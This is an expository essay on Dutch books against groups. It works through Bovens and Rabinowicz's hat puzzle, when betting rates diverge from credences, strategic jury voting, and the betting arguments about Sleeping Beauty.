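Philosophers discussed a close relative of the urn game some years before Yudkowsky's post. It grew out of a guessing game in Todd Ebert's 1998 doctoral thesis. Three players each wear a black or white hat and see only the other two hats. Each player either guesses the colour of her own hat or passes, and the group wins a prize if somebody guesses right and nobody guesses wrong. The best plan is for a player to guess only if she sees two hats of the same colour, and then to name the other colour. This plan wins in six of the eight possible arrangements. Bovens (2006), in *Four brides for twelve brothers*, recalls that Wlodek Rabinowicz suggested in a 2001 e-mail that someone could use such hats to take money from a group of individually rational people. Bovens and Rabinowicz later worked on the idea together and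 decided that the scheme fails.

### Two bets on three hats

*The Puzzle of the Hats* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2010) describes three players who want only to make the group as rich as possible. In the dark, each gets a black or a white hat, with equal chances and independently of the others. Let A be the claim that the hats are not all the same colour. A is true in six of the eight equally likely arrangements, so each player's credence in it is 3/4.

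When the lights go on, each player sees the other two hats. If they differ, she knows that A is true. If they match, A depends only on her own hat, and her credence in A drops to 1/2. At least one player must see a matching pair, since there are three hats and only two colours. Exactly one player does if A is true, and all three do if A is false.

A bookmaker tries to profit from the drop in credence. Before the lights go on, he sells the group a ticket for $3 that pays $4 if A is true. Afterwards he offers to buy one such ticket for $2, choosing the seller at random if several players volunteer. The first price is fair at a credence of 3/4 and the second at 1/2, so it seems that the group should buy and that a player who sees a matching pair should be willing to sell.

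| | A is true | A is false |
|---|---|---|
| Group buys a ticket for $3 | +$1 | −$3 |
| A player sells a ticket for $2 | −$2 | +$2 |
| Total | −$1 | −$1 |

This is a Dutch book against a group. The loss is puzzling because the players share their money and their aim, began with the same credences, and each updated correctly. If each player were self-interested, the loss would be no stranger than the result of a prisoner's dilemma.

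The conflict has the same form as the one in the urn game. Before the lights go on, the policy of selling on a matching pair has an expected value of (3/4)(−2) + (1/4)(2) = −$1. For a player who then sees a matching pair, the expected value is (1/2)(−2) + (1/2)(2) = $0. A player who sees two different hats knows that someone else will lose the group $2. Each player has an even chance of seeing a matching pair, so the policy's initial value is the average of $0 and −$2, which is −$1.

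### Why nobody should sell

Suppose Alice sees a matching pair, and each of the others who also sees one steps forward with probability p. If Alice steps forward, the sale is certain to go ahead and is worth 0.

If she holds back, the result depends on A. If A is true, the other two see different hats, so nobody sells and the group loses nothing. If A is false, both of them see matching pairs, and the chance that at least one steps forward is 1 − (1 − p)^2 = p(2 − p). The group then gains $2. Holding back is therefore worth

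(1/2)(0) + (1/2)(2)p(2 − p) = p(2 − p),

which is positive whenever p is above zero. If the others have any inclination to sell, Alice should leave it to them. They can reason the same way, so the only symmetric equilibrium, in which all three use the same p, is that nobody sells. The bookmaker cannot buy his second ticket and the Dutch book collapses. At p = 0 both choices are worth nothing, so Alice is as indifferent as a green holder who trusts the others to refuse.

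This analysis assumed that a player who sees two different hats will hold back. In *Bets on Hats*, Bovens and Rabinowicz (2011) dropped that assumption and found another equilibrium. If all three players volunteer regardless of what they see, none of them can stop the sale alone, so none has a reason to change, and the bookmaker gets his dollar. Bovens and Rabinowicz rejected this equilibrium because it isn't trembling-hand perfect. A player who sees two different hats knows that the sale will lose money, and holding back would prevent it if both the others mistakenly failed to volunteer.

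"Nobody sells" barely passes the test. If players are equally likely to volunteer by mistake whatever they see, their mistakes win $2 as often as they lose it, so Alice's options remain tied. A plan in which one named player sells on a matching pair also passes, so the test alone doesn't single out refusal. Bovens and Rabinowicz favour refusal because it treats the players alike.

### Ramsey's bets

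The economist and philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring a belief by the lowest odds at which a person will bet on it. A person's betting rate is the price, as a fraction of the prize, at which she is equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays the prize if the belief is true. Dutch book arguments need a link between beliefs and bets because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains, they use the bets that go with a person's beliefs to infer that the beliefs are faulty.

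Ramsey knew that offering a bet could change the belief it was meant to measure. Bovens and Rabinowicz give two examples. A person may lose confidence in her opinion when somebody offers to bet against it, because that person may be an expert. A smoker who doubts that he can quit may grow more confident once he has bet a large sum that he will. In both cases, the bet is connected with the truth of the claim.

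The hats supply a less obvious connection. Suppose that everyone who sees a matching pair steps forward. Alice is then certain to make the sale if A is true, because she is the only volunteer, but has only a 1/3 chance if A is false. By Bayes' rule,

P(A | Alice makes the sale) = (1)(1/2) / [(1)(1/2) + (1/3)(1/2)] = 3/4.

At 3/4 the ticket is worth $3, and she would be selling it for $2. Her credence in A is still 1/2, but she should not use it to set her price. Bovens and Rabinowicz compare her to someone who wants a friend to drive into town and place a bet on snow at noon. Snow usually follows a cold night, after which the friend's car may not start, so the friend is more likely to place the bet when it will lose.

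The figure of 3/4 is exactly right for a player who keeps her own winnings. She makes the sale two times in three and loses an average of $1 when she does, so stepping forward costs her about 67 cents. In *A Dutch Book for Group Decision-Making?* (2009), Bovens and Rabinowicz reach the same figure by adding up her possible payoffs. But 3/4 suits players with a common purse less well, because Alice should care whether a sale happens only because of her offer, not who makes it. If the others are sure to step forward when they see a matching pair, her offer makes a difference only when A is true. Her credence in A, given that her offer makes a difference, is therefore 1, so the case against selling is stronger than the published calculation suggests.

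A is correlated with Alice's chance of making a sale only if the other players are inclined to sell. If nobody else tries to sell, she can make the sale whether A is true or false. Bovens and Rabinowicz therefore argue by reductio. They suppose that rational players bet at their credences, show that the chance of making the sale would then depend on A, and conclude that rational players would not bet at their credences.

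A person should not use their credence in a claim as a betting rate when the claim's truth is correlated with whether their bet takes effect. They can decline the bet without changing their credence.

### Unanimity instead of one volunteer

A green holder can price her private 80-cent ticket with her credence of 0.9, because the ticket takes effect whichever urn is in use. Her yes vote on the group bet takes effect only when it is pivotal, so for that bet she needs the lower credence from Neal's formula.

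But the two games part company when the others are certain to act.

| | Hats | Urn game |
|---|---|---|
| People able to act if the bet is good | 3 | 18 |
| People able to act if the bet is bad | 1 | 2 |
| What places the bet | One volunteer | A yes from every green holder |
| Best choice if the others are sure to act | Hold back | Say yes |
| Equilibria in which all use the same p | p = 0 | p = 0, p ≈ 0.9553, p = 1 |

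In the hats game, Alice can stop the sale only when she is the sole volunteer, which is when the sale would lose money. In the urn game, a green holder can stop the bet whichever urn is used, and nine times in ten she would be stopping a winning bet. So a player who expects everyone else to follow the simple argument has a reason to reject it in the hats game but to follow it in the urn game.

The planners' values show the same difference. If every player who sees a matching pair sells with probability p, the second bet is worth

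−(3/2)p + (1/2)[1 − (1 − p)^3]

to the group before the lights go on. The slope of this curve is −1.5p(2 − p). It is 1.5 times Alice's gain from stepping forward instead of holding back, and 1.5 is the average number of players who see a matching pair. The value falls all the way from zero to −$1, whereas in the urn game it turns upwards again just before p = 1, and players can get stuck there.

The lesson about betting rates gives no protection at that end of the curve, because a green holder's yes then takes effect whichever urn is in play, and she may properly bet at 0.9. The hat players can escape the bookmaker without a prior agreement, which Bovens and Rabinowicz don't allow them, but the urn players need some reason to expect refusals.

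### A better price

The bookmaker can make his second offer more attractive. If he pays $8/3, or about $2.67, for a ticket that cost the group $3, he still makes a sure 33 cents whenever somebody sells. But the sale now looks good to Alice when she sees a matching pair:

(1/2)(8/3 − 4) + (1/2)(8/3) = +$0.67.

"Nobody sells" is no longer an equilibrium, since any player who sees a matching pair would gain by selling alone. "Everybody sells" isn't one either, because holding back would then be worth (1/2)(8/3) = $1.33, more than selling. If each of the other two players sells with probability p on seeing a matching pair, holding back is worth (4/3)p(2 − p), which equals the 2/3 from selling when p ≈ 0.29. Players who cannot talk beforehand should each sell about 29% of the time when they see a matching pair. If they can talk, they should name one player to sell on a matching pair and have the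 other two hold back.

Bovens and Rabinowicz compare these solutions with three ways Ulysses might handle his series of choices. A naive chooser ignores what his later self will want and ends up jumping into the sea. A sophisticated chooser foresees this and has himself tied to the mast. A resolute chooser, like McClennen's, sticks to his plan without being tied.

| Way of choosing | Who sells on a matching pair | Value of the second bet before the lights go on |
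|---|---|---|
| Naive | Everyone | −$0.33 |
| Sophisticated | Each player, with probability 0.29 | +$0.14 |
| Resolute | One named player | +$0.33 |

A referee doubted the comparison with sophisticated choice, and Bovens and Rabinowicz came to partly agree. Each hat player has to predict people who are simultaneously predicting her, whereas Ulysses can predict what he will do near the sirens without working out what his later self will guess about him.

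This difference matters more in the urn game, where resolute players refuse the bet and naive players accept it. Sophisticated players have no definite answer, because each one's best vote depends on what they expect the others to do.

Rees, in *Why Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, also argues that the players should refuse to sell at $2, but for a different reason. He reasons that three rational players will follow the same strategy, so only one decision is being made. As a group they lose the bet three times in four, so he concludes that they should demand odds of 3 to 1, or $3 for the ticket. This restores the planners' odds, but it also makes the players turn down $2.67, a price at which they could profit. Rees assumes that the players must all act or all hold back, but they can still share a strategy of stepping forward 29% of the time.

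Players with separate purses step forward too often. At $2.67, self-interested players step forward with a probability of about 0.63, and at that probability each expects to earn nothing. Bovens and Rabinowicz compare them to fishermen who send out too many boats and barely make a living. The hat players with a common purse and the twenty urn players with equal shares don't have this problem.

### Deferring to other members of a group

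*Bets on Hats* also discusses when people in a group should defer to one another's credences. Under van Fraassen's reflection principle, a person should defer to her own later credence. The obvious group version is that each member's current credence in a claim, conditional on some member later having a credence of at most k in it, should be at most k. The hat players violate this rule because they are certain that one of them will soon have a credence of 1/2 in A, yet they rightly keep their current credence at 3/4.

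The urn game is an even clearer counterexample. Because both urns contain balls of both colours, the players know before the draw that somebody will soon give the mostly-green urn a probability of only 0.1, and that somebody else will give the mostly-red urn only 0.1. To defer to both, the players would have to give each urn a probability of at most 0.1, even though one of the two is certain to be in play.

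Bovens and Rabinowicz suggest a narrower rule, that a person should defer only to a rational member who started with the same credences as she did and who will have all her current evidence, plus all the evidence that the other rational members with those starting credences will have by then. No hat player qualifies, because nobody sees her own hat, and no green holder qualifies, for a similar reason.

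Groups can still lose to real Dutch books. The philosopher David Christensen described a husband and wife with joint finances who disagree about some claim. A bookmaker can sell a ticket to the more confident spouse and buy it back from the other for less. Only one person can make the second trade, so nobody has a reason to leave it to someone else, and the couple lose money. Christensen thought this cast doubt on Dutch book arguments about belief over time, since nobody thinks spouses must have the same credences.

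Bovens and Rabinowicz reply that he expected too much of such arguments. Suppose someone claims that our credence in "it will rain or it won't" should be 0.9. A person who violates this rule by choosing 0.95 is open to a sure loss, but that doesn't support the rule. A sure loss shows that something is wrong, but not what it is. The couple may differ in their starting credences, or one of them may distrust the other's judgment. Bovens and Rabinowicz argue that the absence of a Dutch book is more informative, because if people can violate a principle without exposing themselves to one, the principle needs revising.

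### Okapis and juries

Voting raises the same difficulty for groups whose members want the same thing but have different information. Bovens and Rabinowicz imagine an expedition sent to find out whether okapis live in a stretch of Congolese rainforest. Okapis are hard to spot but hard to mistake for anything else. If a majority votes that they are present, the government will pay for a costly study, which will be valuable only if okapis live there.

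The vote of someone who has seen nothing matters only if the others are evenly divided. If half of them report okapis, there almost certainly are some, so she should vote yes, though voting no might seem more honest. But if everyone reasons like this, the expedition will report okapis that nobody has seen. One solution, as with the bookmaker's better price, is for people who have seen nothing to vote yes some of the time. Another is to lower the number of yes votes required, so that people can safely vote as their own evidence suggests.

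Juries that must be unanimous to convict are the best-known case. Suppose that each of twelve jurors has independent evidence that is right 80% of the time, and that guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start. A juror whose evidence points to innocence can change the verdict only if the other eleven vote guilty. If they are voting by their evidence, the odds of guilt in that case are 4^11 × (1/4), or more than a million to one, so she has good reason to vote guilty. If all twelve reason like her, they will convict even when all their evidence points to innocence.

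Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, modelled jurors who vote strategically in this way. They found that the unanimity rule may make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* uses the name "Jury Paradox" for their finding that, under unanimity, the chance of convicting an innocent defendant does not approach zero as the jury grows.

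Laboratory results partly support the model. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) put groups of three and six people in a similar position. Under unanimity, many voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their private information favored the other option. The theory predicted individual votes well but group decisions less well. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) added mistrials and communication between jurors to the model. It identified conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium, and showed that unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other voting rule.

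The urn game also requires unanimity, but there a decisive vote is evidence of the opposite kind. Everyone on a jury votes, so eleven honest guilty votes are eleven pieces of evidence for guilt, and a juror whose vote is decisive should join the majority. In the urn game only people with favourable evidence vote, so when the others all vote yes, a green holder learns nothing new about the colours of their balls, only something about how many of them there are. If she thinks the others might well refuse, she learns from a decisive vote that she should not join them.

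### Sleeping Beauty's betting rate

In 2004 the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock used a Dutch book to argue that Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once on heads and twice on tails, should assign heads a credence of 1/3 when she wakes. Suppose she stays at 1/2. On Sunday she will pay $15 for a ticket that pays $30 on tails, and on each awakening she will pay $10 for a ticket that pays $20 on heads. She finishes with

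- −15 + 10 = −$5 on heads
- +15 − 10 − 10 = −$5 on tails.

At a credence of 1/3 she would turn down the waking tickets and escape the loss.

Bradley and Leitgeb, in *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, agree that Beauty should bet as if heads had a probability of 1/3, but deny that her credence in heads must be 1/3. They describe a person who is offered a bet on heads after a fair coin toss. She knows that if the coin landed heads, forgeries she cannot tell from real notes will have replaced all the money involved. Her credence in heads stays at 1/2, but she should refuse the bet at any odds because any winnings would be worthless. They think Beauty is in much the same position, because she is offered a second bet only if the coin landed tails, when a bet on heads is sure to lose.

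Bovens and Rabinowicz reject the comparison with the hats, though the cases look alike. Beauty's bet is real whenever she seems to be offered one, whereas the forgery victim's is real only if the coin landed tails. The coin affects how many bets Beauty gets, but that bears on her present choice only if she treats accepting now as evidence that she accepts on the other awakening. An evidential decision theorist treats it that way, but a causal one does not.

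Bovens and Rabinowicz also give another argument for 1/3, based on one by the philosopher Adam Elga. If Beauty learned that it was Monday, she should think heads and tails equally likely, since she would wake on Monday in either case. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she should think Monday and Tuesday equally likely. The three possible awakenings are therefore equally probable, and the coin landed heads in only one of them.

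An evidential decision theorist who accepts this credence and also counts both tails bets will have a betting rate of only 1/5. A ticket that costs $10 and pays $50 on heads then seems fair to her:

(1/3)(40) + (2/3)(−20) = 0.

A bookmaker can exploit this too. He sells her a ticket on Sunday for $30 that pays $60 on heads, and on each awakening buys from her, for $10, a ticket that pays $50 on heads. She loses $10 however the coin lands. The same double counting makes the evidential bettor lose in Briggs's game. A credence of 1/3 with causal decision theory avoids it, as does a credence of 1/2 with evidential decision theory. Both combinations give a betting rate of 1/3, so the bets cannot settle which is right. Bovens and Rabinowicz prefer the first because the second implies that Beauty should raise her credence in heads to 2/3 on learning that it is Monday, which they find hard to accept.

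Ape in the coat, who defends 1/2, agrees in *Beauty and the Bets* that betting odds cannot decide the matter. The odds depend on the product of a probability and a payoff, so a halfer who counts the tails payoff twice and a thirder who counts it once will accept the same bets. He thinks a variant called Technicolor Sleeping Beauty favours halfers, however. The room is red on one day and blue on the other, in random order, and Beauty's bet counts only once per experiment however often she makes it. Suppose she can risk $3 to win $2 on tails. If she bets on every awakening, she loses an average of 50 cents. If she bets only when the room is red, she always bets on tails but only half the time on heads, and she expects

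(1/2)(2) − (1/2)(1/2)(3) = +$0.25.

One reader replied that thirders can follow this strategy too, and the calculation is consistent with that. The strategy works for the same reason as naming one hat player to sell at the better price. The colour of the room lets Beauty give her two awakenings different instructions, so she keeps every win and avoids half the losses.
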